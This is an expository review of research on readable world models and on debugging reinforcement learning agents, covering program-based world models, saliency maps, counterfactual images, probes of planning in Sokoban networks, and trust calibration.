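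The upper level also helps with repairs, because it gives each mismatch a label. In Baba Is You, players push word blocks to change the rules of the game. When TheoryCoder's agent formed the rule "rock is flag", its program failed to predict that the rocks would turn into flags. GPT-4o received this mismatch labelled with the abstract action, "form rule", and added the missing rule. Sometimes the planner finds no solution because the program lacks a rule the agent has never seen in operation. The agent then tries other abstract actions whose conditions are met, in the hope of producing a mismatch to learn from.

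TheoryCoder solved all 13 levels of Baba Is You with seven calls to GPT-4o. Four of those calls were for one level, in which a rock pushed into "goop" should destroy both. The first revision removed the rock but left the goop. The second removed the goop when the player's character touched it, the third changed an unrelated rule about a flag, and the fourth was correct. GPT-4o repaired the program, but partly by trial and error.

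Counting calls measures ease of repair, at least when the repair is automatic. However, the comparison was with another language model, o1, which planned directly without a separate world model. It used 39 calls and failed five levels. Ahmed and colleagues write that neural world models cannot easily be modified in response to a few observations, but they didn't test one. In a further run, they gave o1 the true transition model and a winning abstract plan for each level, and it still needed 37 calls and failed four levels. Reading a correct world model apparently helped o1 little, so TheoryCoder's advantage probably came from running its model inside a planner.

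### A world model made of many small programs

TheoryCoder's games are deterministic, and a single program can describe each one. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, argue that using a single program fails even for Atari games, because a language model would have to find a very long program that gets everything right. Their method instead produces hundreds of small programs, called "experts". Each expert predicts one regularity, for example that a player who presses left on a platform moves left at 2 units per step.

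An expert's prediction becomes a probability distribution over one property of an object, such as its horizontal speed. Most of the probability goes to the value that the program sets, and a little goes to every other value. If the expert's condition doesn't hold, all values get the same probability. The method then multiplies the distributions together:

$$p(o) = \frac{1}{Z}\prod_i p_i(o)^{\theta_i}$$

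Here $o$ is a possible next value, $p_i$ is the distribution from expert $i$, $\theta_i$ is that expert's weight, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a ball has reached a wall. An expert on free flight, with weight 1, gives a probability of 0.9 that the ball continues and 0.1 that it bounces. An expert on walls, with weight 2, gives probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95.

$$\text{continues: } 0.9 \times 0.05^2 = 0.00225 \qquad \text{bounces: } 0.1 \times 0.95^2 = 0.09025$$

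Dividing each product by the sum of the two gives a probability of about 0.02 for continuing and 0.98 for bouncing. Away from the wall, the second expert gives both outcomes a probability of 0.5. This scales both products equally, so the prediction is again 0.9 for continuing and 0.1 for bouncing. Someone can therefore add a rule about walls without rewriting the rule about flight.

To learn the experts, GPT-4o reads a short stretch of play and lists possible causes for each change. If the player's speed changes while he is touching both a ladder and an unidentified object, it proposes both as causes. It then turns each proposal into a program. Many of these guesses are wrong, so an optimiser finds the experts' weights that make the recorded play most probable and discards every expert whose weight falls below 0.01. The process repeats as the agent collects more data.

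Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the method on Pong and on Montezuma's Revenge, where the player must avoid a skull and climb several ladders to reach a key. They also built an altered version of each game, with three balls and three opponents in Pong and a new arrangement of ladders and enemies in Montezuma's Revenge. In the table, PPO is a widely used model-free algorithm, and WorldCoder is an earlier method that writes a single program, combined here with the same planner.

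| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing actions | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World needed only a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames for each original game and at most 3,000 steps by its agent. PPO needed more than a million steps to overtake it in Pong, but PoE-World's agent still lost its games there by about 21 points to 9, a score of −12.3. In Montezuma's Revenge, it was the only agent to collect the key, which the demonstration never did. But the planner succeeded in only 5 of 9 tries, and the researchers counted repeated runs with the same world model as part of training.

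They also measured the effect of a few extra rules that exclude impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are not level with the top of the conveyor belt he stands on. Without these rules, the planner succeeded in 2 of 9 tries instead of 5, but the proportion of next observations that the model predicted exactly fell only from 0.31 to 0.30. Nine tries are too few for a firm conclusion, but an engineer who tested the model only by its average accuracy could easily have missed a fault that mattered for planning.

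WorldCoder's single program had more obvious faults, letting the player fly around the map and including bullets that don't exist in the game. Both systems used the same planner, so PoE-World's better results must come from its world model. The results don't show a benefit of readability, because both models are code. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that dividing a model into parts is a separate choice from writing it as a program, since engineers can also divide a neural network.

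Nobody measured how easily a person can repair the resulting model, which runs to more than 4,000 lines for Montezuma's Revenge. Each expert is short, but a prediction depends on every expert that applies at that moment and on their weights. If the wall expert had a weight of 1 instead of 2, the probability of a bounce would fall from 0.98 to 0.68 with no change to the code. The optimiser also fits the weights jointly, so an engineer who deletes one bad expert may have to refit the remaining weights.

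### Updating a model when the environment changes

A world model can also become wrong because the environment has changed. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (Shindo, Deng and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with SCoBots and GRAIL, describes an agent that a language model updates by editing separate entries. The agent chooses actions using weighted rules. It predicts an action's results, such as a reward or a lost life, using a list of "mechanisms", which can also supply facts to the rules.

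The method tests these mechanisms by saving the game at some point, running a short sequence of actions, and comparing the outcome with what the mechanisms predicted. The sequence can differ from anything the agent has done. The rules that engineers wrote for the Tug of War agent could also test imagined futures, but they could only show that a prediction was impossible, whereas running the game shows the correct outcome. The method requires an environment that a program can save and restore, so it can't be used with a robot in a real kitchen.

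On sequences of this kind, the mechanisms scored 0.61 out of 1 in Kangaroo, 0.55 in Seaquest and 0.38 in King Kong, counting only things that changed. A decision tree trained on the same amount of data scored 0.21, 0.17 and 0.14. The mechanisms are clearly better but still get a large share of the consequences wrong.

Before accepting an edit, the method measures four things: the game score, the accuracy of the agent's answers to questions about the game, and the accuracy of its predictions on recorded and on newly tested sequences. If $\Delta V_j$ is the change in measure $j$, the usual condition is

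$$\Delta V_j \ge \tau_j \ \text{ for at least one } j, \qquad \Delta V_k \ge -\rho_k \ \text{ for every } k$$

An edit must improve at least one measure by a set amount $\tau_j$ and must not lower any measure by more than its tolerance $\rho_k$. A separate exception allows the repair of a confirmed error in a mechanism. The Tug of War studies did not reach this last step of debugging.

The researchers then changed one rule in each game and gave their agent and a PPO agent 20,000 more frames to adapt. The table shows each agent's score as a fraction of its score in the original game.

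| Change | PPO, before adapting | PPO, after | Explicit model, before adapting | Explicit model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: faster monkeys | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Seaquest: oxygen runs out faster | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| King Kong: faster bombs | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Here the researchers did measure ease of updating, and they found a large difference. The agent with the explicit model regained between 64% and 79% of what it had lost, while PPO regained about a quarter. The agent with the explicit model also lost less to begin with, but that has nothing to do with repair.

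The reason for the difference is less clear. PPO has no world model and learns slowly, so 20,000 frames give it little chance to adapt. The explicit agent also benefits from whatever the language model already knows. Shindo and colleagues had built a more suitable control but left it out of this experiment. In that agent, a language model also edits the rules, but without the questions or the tests of its mechanisms. No person edited any of the agents, so the results apply only to automatic repair.

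A comparison with a neural world model gives a more mixed picture. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, describes WorldCloner, which learns a world model as a set of rules. It widens a rule's conditions when a new observation falls just outside them, and splits a rule that an observation contradicts. After a change, the updated rules simulate the new environment so that a neural policy can practise in it. Balloch compared it with PPO and with Dreamer, an agent that learns a neural world model, in small grid worlds:

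| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | Dreamer adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO |
| Lava becomes safe, which opens a shortcut | WorldCloner adapted faster than PPO, and Dreamer never found the shortcut |
| Lava becomes harmful | Dreamer and WorldCloner adapted equally fast, and PPO did not fully recover |

The readable model did better than the neural one in one case, worse in another and equally well in the third, but each average comes from only three runs. WorldCloner uses its rules only to train the policy, as SAC-D does with its critic, so the rules are not strictly an interpretable internal model.

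Balloch also proposes a concept bottleneck world model, which is a neural world model with a layer of named concepts, such as whether a mug is in the microwave. On a collection of simulated robot tasks, the layer predicted the concepts with an average accuracy of 91.9%. Even at that accuracy, if a decision depended on ten concepts with independent errors, all ten would be right only 43% of the time. Accuracy can also be misleading for rare concepts, because a layer that always predicts "no" is 95% accurate on a concept that is true in 5% of images.

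Concept accuracy measures whether people can rely on what they read in a world model, which is only one premise of the argument that readable models are easier to repair. An experimenter could test repair directly by correcting a wrong concept and checking whether the world model's later predictions, and then the agent's actions, improve.

### Separating perception errors from errors in the dynamics

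A plan can fail even when the world model is correct, because the agent may have misjudged the starting state. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) separates these errors from errors in the world model in four simulated control tasks. In the first condition, the planner gets object positions from image-processing software. In the second, it gets the true positions. In the third, it gets the true positions and uses the simulation's own physics engine instead of the learned world model. The table gives the percentage of 50 attempts that succeeded.

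| Task | Learned model, positions from images | Learned model, true positions | Physics engine, true positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving between two rooms | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Reaching with an arm | 60 | 72 | 100 |
| Pushing a block | 22 | 22 | 96 |
| Moving a cube | 66 | 86 | 94 |
| Mean | 61.0 | 69.0 | 97.5 |

An engineer can use these numbers to decide what to fix first. In the cube task, better perception would recover 20 of the 28 points lost. In the pushing task it would recover none, because the problem is in how the learned model predicts contact between the pusher and the block. But this diagnosis works by swapping parts, not by reading them, so an engineer could do the same with a neural world model that takes object positions as input.

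The experiment also doesn't test how perception errors affect learning, because the world models learned from true positions and used images only during planning. If the training data contain errors, the usual loop will treat them as mismatches, and a language model might then write a rule to explain a sudden jump that was only a mistake in locating the ball. Such mistakes can be large. When Bai and Xiong asked a vision-language model to describe images of the pushing task, it usually named the objects correctly, but its typical position error was 236 pixels.

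Reading the code can also help find another kind of error. For each task in VisualPatchWorld, people supply a few possible forms of the dynamics, short experiments select one, and an optimiser fits its constants to predict several steps ahead. In the arm task, the selected program updates the joint angles and calculates the fingertip's position from them. Two other methods instead had a language model write the program freely, and both produced one in which the fingertip moves as if it weren't attached to an arm. Anyone who knows how an arm works could find this fault by reading a few lines. The two methods succeeded in 8% and 6% of attempts, compared with 72% for VisualPatchWorld.

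However, a fault that is easy to see may not be worth repairing. Bai and Xiong say the model learned for the two-room task has no walls, so imagined paths pass straight through the real ones. The planner still succeeded in 96% of attempts, so fixing this obvious bug could raise the success rate by at most four percentage points. The error probably matters little because the agent observes its real position and plans again every few steps.

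Bai and Xiong write that when a neural model's prediction fails, there is no equation or program to inspect and repair. Their experiments measure planning and don't include repairs by hand, but they suggest that readability may reduce performance. The best neural world model in the comparison averaged 85.8%, but it learned from images under different conditions, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The strongest of the earlier code-based methods averaged 45.5%, and an adapted version of PoE-World, without its original planner or its updates during play, averaged 27.0%.

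### When a neural world model gets failures wrong

Robotics researchers also use neural world models to debug a robot's policy, with the model serving as a test environment rather than as part of the agent. The model generates what the robot's cameras would see after each action, and the policy acts in this generated world instead of the real one. If the policy succeeds about as often in both, researchers take this as evidence that the world model is reliable.

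Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, asked whether a world model's failures also match the real ones. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of real attempts, reaches for the wrong object in 10%, and drops the right one in 30%. A world model might reproduce the 60% but reverse the other two figures. The engineers would then work on how the robot chooses objects, when the main problem is its grip. The benchmark measures this error by averaging the differences for the two types of failure, which gives 20 percentage points here.

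Researchers tested seven world models against two conventional simulators and a real humanoid robot. In one simulator, with 20 two-armed tasks and five policies, the average error for the types of failure ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 points, depending on the world model. They also compared the stage at which each policy failed. All seven models, including the one that tracked success rates best, were poor at reproducing the differences between policies.

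A third test looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving a basket slightly, that make a policy start to fail. In the same simulator, 95.2% of the world models' responses understated how much the success rate changed. An engineer who relied on these models might therefore approve a policy for conditions in which it fails.

Zhang and colleagues compare these generative models with one another, so their results don't show that a program would represent failures better. The studies of code-based models mostly report scores, planning success and prediction accuracy, which can hide the same problem. Failures may be especially hard to capture in a program that a language model writes from recorded play. If the robot rarely drops anything during recording, the language model has little evidence for a rule about slipping objects. A person reading the program would then have to notice that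 a rule is missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong one.

### Hidden state and the cost of preparation

Some rules depend on things that a single observation doesn't show. Whether a fall kills the player in Montezuma's Revenge may depend on how long he has been falling. A shared variable could record the length of the fall, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that adding one could require changes to every expert. They instead give each expert the full history of observations and actions, from which it can calculate any hidden quantity it uses. This keeps the experts independent, but several may calculate the same quantity in different ways, and an engineer would have to find and correct each calculation.

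Writing these models also takes money and time. One run of PoE-World cost $20 in language model calls and took about eight hours. Most planning runs then finished within a day, using about 100 processors for part of the work. The researchers had to correct the object detector by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

TheoryCoder depends on people to write its abstract actions, and small omissions can ruin a plan. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes into holes, Ahmed and colleagues had to specify that storing one box must not leave another stuck in a corner. This work cut the planning time for one level from 150 seconds to 0.4, but they concede that writing such abstractions is tedious and that people may disagree about which ones are right. VisualPatchWorld also needs people to supply possible forms of the dynamics for each new task. Any comparison with retraining a neural world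 model should count this preparation as well as the repair itself.

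## Can an ordinary neural agent be understood well enough after training?

Building a readable agent takes a lot of preparation. A rival view is that engineers should instead train an ordinary neural agent for performance and study its internals afterwards. If that is enough to find and repair faults, they avoid any loss of performance from making the agent readable, and they can also examine agents that already exist. The difficulty is making sure that their explanations accurately describe how the agent works.

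### Importance maps

An importance map, or saliency map, marks the areas of an image that most affect the agent's output. If blurring a ball in the image lowers the probability of the action "left" from 0.8 to 0.3, the map highlights the ball. Instead of blurring, some methods paint over an object or calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output.

Researchers have read strategies into such maps with little direct evidence. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, in 11 of the papers, that relied on importance maps. All 46 assumed the agent was focusing on the bright areas, and 40 also tried to explain its behaviour. Only three were supported by more direct experimental evidence. Some were hardly testable, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

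Atrey and colleagues turned explanations of this kind into predictions about altered games. They used ToyBox, a set of Atari games in which a program can change the position of any object. The game itself could produce the resulting images, whereas an agent never sees a blurred image in training.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top layers. The gap was bright in one agent's maps, but when the researchers shifted the bricks, it became dimmer on the left and brighter on the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern. The first maps fit a popular story that agents learn to aim at such tunnels, but if that story is right, the gap should stay bright wherever it is.

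In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. The researchers replaced it with false scores: one that returned to zero every few steps, one that jumped at random, one that never changed, and one that counted down from 3,000. These lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because it died early, yet the score's brightness changed over time in almost the same way in each case. Measurements over 1,000 frames also gave little support to the impression that enemies looked brighter near the player because the agent had learned to watch for collisions. Distance and brightness were at most weakly related, and moving the enemies closer had almost no effect.

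These tests cover one agent in each of two games, and the Breakout test may be too strict, since an agent that had learned to aim only at tunnels on the right would fail it. The Amidar result is partly a success for the maps, because they revealed a surprising dependence on the score that turned out to be real. An engineer could respond by covering the score during training. However, the map did not show how the agent used the score, and the explanation about enemies was wrong. Atrey and colleagues therefore recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, not to explain behaviour. The Pong case supports this advice, because maps that highlighted the ball and both paddles had not revealed which one the agent followed.

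### Showing what would change the action

A counterfactual state is a slightly altered image in which the agent would act differently. In an example from Space Invaders, a game about shooting rows of approaching aliens, the agent moves left and shoots. In the counterfactual state one alien is missing, and the agent moves right. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, produce such images as follows:

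1. An encoder compresses the game image into 16 numbers. Its training penalises it if another network can predict the agent's action probabilities from them, so the numbers describe the scene without the details that inform the choice.
2. A generator learns to redraw the image from these numbers and the agent's action probabilities. It needs the probabilities to restore the missing details.
3. To explain why the agent did not move right, the program makes a small change to the agent's internal activity that raises the probability of "right", and records the new action probabilities.
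4. The generator redraws the image using the new probabilities.

The counterfactual state is $s' = G(E(s), p')$, where $G$ is the generator, $E(s)$ is the encoded image and $p'$ is the new set of probabilities. The agent never receives the finished image as input in these four steps, so an engineer should feed the image to the agent and check that the action changes. The generator also makes mistakes. It drew two submarines in one Seaquest image, where there should be only one, and it sometimes loses small objects such as shots.

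Olson and colleagues tested whether the images help non-experts in machine learning find a flawed agent. They trained one Space Invaders agent normally and another with its own ship hidden from it. The two scored almost equally, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching them play. Sixty participants played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent, and said which one was malfunctioning and what it could not see. They then studied ten moments from each agent's play, each with an explanation, and ticked the objects the agent seemed to attend to. After seeing a summary of their ticks, they answered the original questions again.

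Half of the participants saw generated images. The others saw real frames that a program had picked from 25 million steps of play as the closest matches in which the agent acted differently.

| Participants who | Generated images: before | Generated images: after | Real frames: before | Real frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the flawed agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Chose the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
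| Could not tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Also identified the flaw | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

Practice probably doesn't explain the improvement, because the group with real frames practiced just as much and did worse. Many of the closest real frames differed from the original in several irrelevant ways, which confused people. Random guessing would get both the agent and the flaw right one time in eight, or about four times among 30 people, so the five correct diagnoses in that group are little better than chance.

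The 18 correct diagnoses are good evidence that non-experts can sometimes locate a fault in an opaque agent. But the task was much narrower than ordinary debugging. Participants knew that one of two agents was faulty, chose the flaw from a list of four, and did not have to repair it. The ship never moved in any of the flawed agent's generated images, which is a strong clue. The researchers had also adjusted a training setting for this agent to make the changes in its images easier to see, and an engineer facing an unknown fault might not know to do this.

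*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a later method, GANterfactual-RL, which translates the original image into a similar one from the group of states in which the agent takes the other action. It doesn't need the agent's internal activity.

### Finding a plan in a network's activity

Counterfactual states concern one action at a time, so they show little about what an agent will do twenty moves later. To look for a longer plan, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from the network's internal activity. A probe may find information that the network never uses, so researchers also need to intervene by changing the activity and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

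Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, applied both steps to Sokoban. Their version has four boxes and four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent has no built-in world model. Its network has three layers of memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers per square in each layer. It updates this memory three times before every move. Such agents solve more levels if they have to wait before their first move, which suggests planning but doesn't prove it.

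For each square, one probe predicts whether the agent will later push a box off it, and in which direction. The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. A second probe predicts whether the agent will step onto the square, and from which side. Each answer $k$ receives a score

$$l_k = w_k \cdot g$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers for that square and $w_k$ is a list of weights that the probe learns. The answer with the highest score wins. With five answers, the probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself. Probes that received the board instead of the network's activity did far worse, which shows that the network had already done most of the work.

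The researchers drew the probes' outputs as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected routes, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In one level, the arrows first showed a route that took a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few updates, they changed to a longer route that left the corridor open. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the arrows predicted its later moves more accurately.

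To change the plan, they added a probe's weights to the activity at a square:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

For example, suppose $g$ has two numbers instead of 32 and equals $(2, 1.5)$. If the weights for "left" are $(1, 0)$ and those for "never" are $(0, 1)$, "left" scores 2 and "never" scores 1.5, so "left" wins. Adding the weights for "never" to $g$ gives $g' = (2, 2.5)$, and "never" wins.

Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. To steer it onto the long one, they added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size. The table gives success rates in per cent.

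| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

Random disturbances also often diverted the agent, so the control was necessary. The probe weights worked much better in most cases, though their advantage was smaller for boxes in the first layer. This is strong evidence that the plan influences the agent's actions.

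The group also came close to repairing a failure. The agent failed all of another 200 levels, in which a tempting first push blocks a corridor that it needs later. The arrows in similar levels suggest that it failed because it moved before the route back from the far end of the corridor had reached the entrance. Adding the missing part of the plan to the network's activity let the agent solve levels that it otherwise failed. But the researchers had to know the right move for each level, and the network's weights stayed the same, so the agent would still fail the next such level. Letting the agent wait a few steps, which requires no probe, solved the vast majority of these levels.

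### From the plan to the weights behind it

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network of the same type and found a plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. The circling gives the network time to compute before an irreversible push, and training encourages it. An engineer who mistook the circling for a fault and penalised it might have made the agent worse.

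The same network can be read without a probe. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all of them in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that 59 represent routes for the agent or the boxes. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that a box on that square will go right. Another 16 channels represent things like the next action or the positions of targets. The researchers could find no pattern in the remaining 21.

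The researchers tested these labels by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 route channels lowered the proportion of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen route channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference. They also tried to make the agent take a different action by changing its internal activity. For box movements, this succeeded in 86.3% of cases through the channels and 82.5% through a probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%.

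Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find a predictive representation, not a causal one, because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This conclusion seems too strong for boxes, where probes did nearly as well. For the agent's own movements, it is a useful warning that a probe can predict behaviour but be a poor way to change it.

The researchers could then trace how the weights build a route. Some weights copy activity from one square to the next in the direction of travel. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and cancels it. Where two routes compete for a square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. The weights encode where each push moves a box, so the network had learned part of a transition model. The route channels also fit the definition of an interpretable internal model, although nobody designed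 them to be one.

The researchers understood what the network's weights do well enough to correct it by hand. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but after they multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the agent could hold longer routes together and solved a 40 by 40 level. This is the clearest example here of such a correction to an ordinary network. A single level is weak evidence, though, and an engineer would also have to check that the change doesn't harm play on ordinary boards.

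The researchers also found a mismatch between the agent's route planning and its reward. The agent loses 0.1 points for each move, but the activity in the route channels doesn't reflect a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects to its target first, and they used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. The mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but an engineer could not have detected it from the agent's scores.

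### How far does the Sokoban result reach?

Sokoban suits this kind of study unusually well. Its plans are routes on a board, and the network's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers could guess which concepts to look for and where. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks of the same design. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a different type of network and preliminary results from a simplified Pac-Man, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) turns the Sokoban findings into criteria for emergent planning. Some of these criteria, such as routes that grow from both boxes and targets, would have to be redefined for almost any other task.

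A sparse autoencoder reduces the need to guess what an agent represents. It is a second network that re-expresses the agent's activity as a set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. People then work out what each feature responds to. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a small agent that must learn by trial and error which shapes belong in which buckets. Some features matched concepts in the task, and others matched particular actions under a particular rule. This evidence is correlational, and interventions like those in Sokoban would show whether the features also drive the agent's behaviour.

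Probes also go out of date. Bush and colleagues had to train new ones for every stage of the agent's training that they examined, and *General agents contain world models* (2025) notes that probes and sparse autoencoders may need retraining whenever the agent or its environment changes. Debugging often involves retraining the agent, so the engineer then needs a new probe to check the repair. The same paper instead derives a world model from the agent's choices, but it does so to show that the agent has learned the real dynamics within some margin of error, rather than to recover the model the agent uses. An engineer therefore could not rely on the derived model to find a mistaken prediction.

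### Extracting rules from behaviour

Inductive logic programming searches for short logical rules that cover a set of examples and exclude counterexamples, using a vocabulary that people supply. It requires no access to a network's activity. In the paddle game, the vocabulary might include "ball left of paddle" and "ball falling", and the search might produce, from recorded play, the rule that the agent moves left if both are true.

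*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) extracts logical rules from single agents and from groups of agents that cooperate or compete. The network still chooses the actions, so the rules are a post hoc explanation. The paper proposes measures of how well the rules for each action match the agent's behaviour and how much each named feature matters. Other measures compare two sets of rules by wording or by meaning.

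The comparison could be valuable after a repair, because two versions of an agent may earn the same reward while following different rules. An engineer who looked only at the reward would miss the change. A poor match between rules and behaviour is harder to interpret, because the agent may be erratic or the rules' vocabulary may lack a feature the agent relies on. Even a close match can mislead. In Pong, for example, rules about the ball and rules about the opponent's paddle would fit recorded play almost equally well.

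### What a debugger gets from each method

| Method | Noticing a problem | Locating the fault | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance maps | Raise suspicions that someone must test by changing the game | Mark an area of the image but not how the agent uses it | May suggest hiding an input |
| Counterfactual states | Helped people pick the flawed agent out of two | Helped 18 of 30 people pick the flaw from a list | Not tested |
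| Probes and interventions | Can reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out | Show which part of the plan is wrong | Corrected single episodes in Sokoban |
| Analysis of weights | Revealed a mismatch with the reward | Identifies the weights responsible | One change let an agent solve a much larger level |
| Extracted rules | Can reveal a change between two versions of an agent | Name conditions that accompany an action | Engineers still have to change the network |

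Researchers can partly understand an ordinary agent after training. They have found a plan inside one, redirected it and even improved the weights that produce it. But the deeper methods took expert teams a great deal of work on a single game that was convenient to study, and engineers who use the easier methods still have to do most of the debugging by other means. None of these experiments compared repairs of the same fault in an ordinary agent and an equally capable readable one, so they don't show which is easier to repair. That probably depends on how often the agent changes, because the designers of a readable agent do most of the work once, while people who study an ordinary agent may have to repeat much of theirs after every round of training.

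Many language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning before they act. Engineers can read this text without a probe, and it sometimes includes corrections of earlier mistakes, as Bush and colleagues note of the model DeepSeek-R1. But the text may not show how the network chose its action. The network's activity may already determine the action before the first word, or the text may omit the consideration that decided it. An experimenter can test for this by altering a step in the reasoning and checking whether the action changes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) instead looks for the plan in the network's activity, using an agent that finds its way across a grid. It uses a decoder to predict the whole route at once from the activity just before the reasoning begins and again just after it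 ends. If the decoder can recover the full route before the reasoning begins, the text may only describe a choice that the network has already made.

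## Do readable agents help people trust them when they should?

Any explanation, including a language model's written reasoning, may lead people to trust an agent more without helping them know when to rely on it.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on an agent. Trustworthiness is a property of the agent. For example, a paddle agent that returns nearly every slow ball is trustworthy on slow balls, whatever anyone thinks of it. Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's trustworthiness in each situation. An explanation can change how much someone trusts an agent, but it doesn't change the agent's trustworthiness unless someone uses it to repair the agent.

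Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who advocates interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, and her colleagues argue that such models let people decide whether to trust them, and that people may decide not to. For example, the high scores of the Pong agent that followed its opponent's paddle gave people a reason to trust it, but its decision tree gave them a reason not to, at least in any game where the opponent might behave differently. A readable agent that lowers trust can therefore be a success, but a study that counts only higher trust ratings as a benefit would record it as a failure.

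Readable rules help people decide when to trust an agent only if they can tell good rules from bad ones, and a passenger may not know which of a self-driving car's rules are dangerous. The fault must also be visible in the part people read, and it isn't in the driving system that labels pedestrians as red lights.

### How more trust can lead to worse decisions

Suppose a paddle agent faces 100 balls. It returns all 70 slow ones and misses all 30 fast ones. Before each ball, a person decides whether to take over or let the agent play. The person returns half of the slow balls and half of the fast balls they play. They should therefore leave every slow ball to the agent and take over for every fast one.

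The agent then gains an explanation, which displays its rule: "move to where the ball will land". The rule is faithful and sounds sensible. It doesn't mention that the paddle is too slow to get there in time when the ball is fast. These invented results show what might happen:

| | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Slow balls left to the agent, out of 70 | 60 | 68 |
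| Fast balls left to the agent, out of 30 | 10 | 24 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 80 | 74 |
| Balls returned, out of 100 | 75 | 72 |

The person reports more trust in the agent and relies on it for 92 balls instead of 70. But they make more wrong decisions, because the explanation leads them to leave 14 more fast balls to an agent that misses every one. With perfect calibration, they would return 85.

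The right overall amount of reliance doesn't guarantee good decisions. Without the explanation, the person leaves 70 balls to the agent, which is the number it can return, but 20 of the 100 decisions are wrong. To detect these errors, an experimenter has to record each decision and know whether the agent would have returned that ball.

In *Why?* (2021), participants rated visual explanations of an agent's policy higher than text explanations for helping them trust the agent. Questionnaire ratings like these can't show whether people would rely on the agent at the right times.

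### Can people describe and predict an agent?

People are more likely to rely on an agent when they should if they understand how it decides, so many studies measure understanding instead of reliance. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) studied 124 people who had never taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game, attacking one of four objects on a map each turn. It learned separate values for six types of reward, such as damaging an enemy fort or a friendly one, and chose the action with the highest total.

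Everyone saw the game and the agent's actions. One group also saw importance maps, another saw bars showing the separate values of each action, a third saw both, and the control group saw neither. At each of 14 turns, participants predicted the agent's choice and then saw what it did, along with any explanation their group received. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

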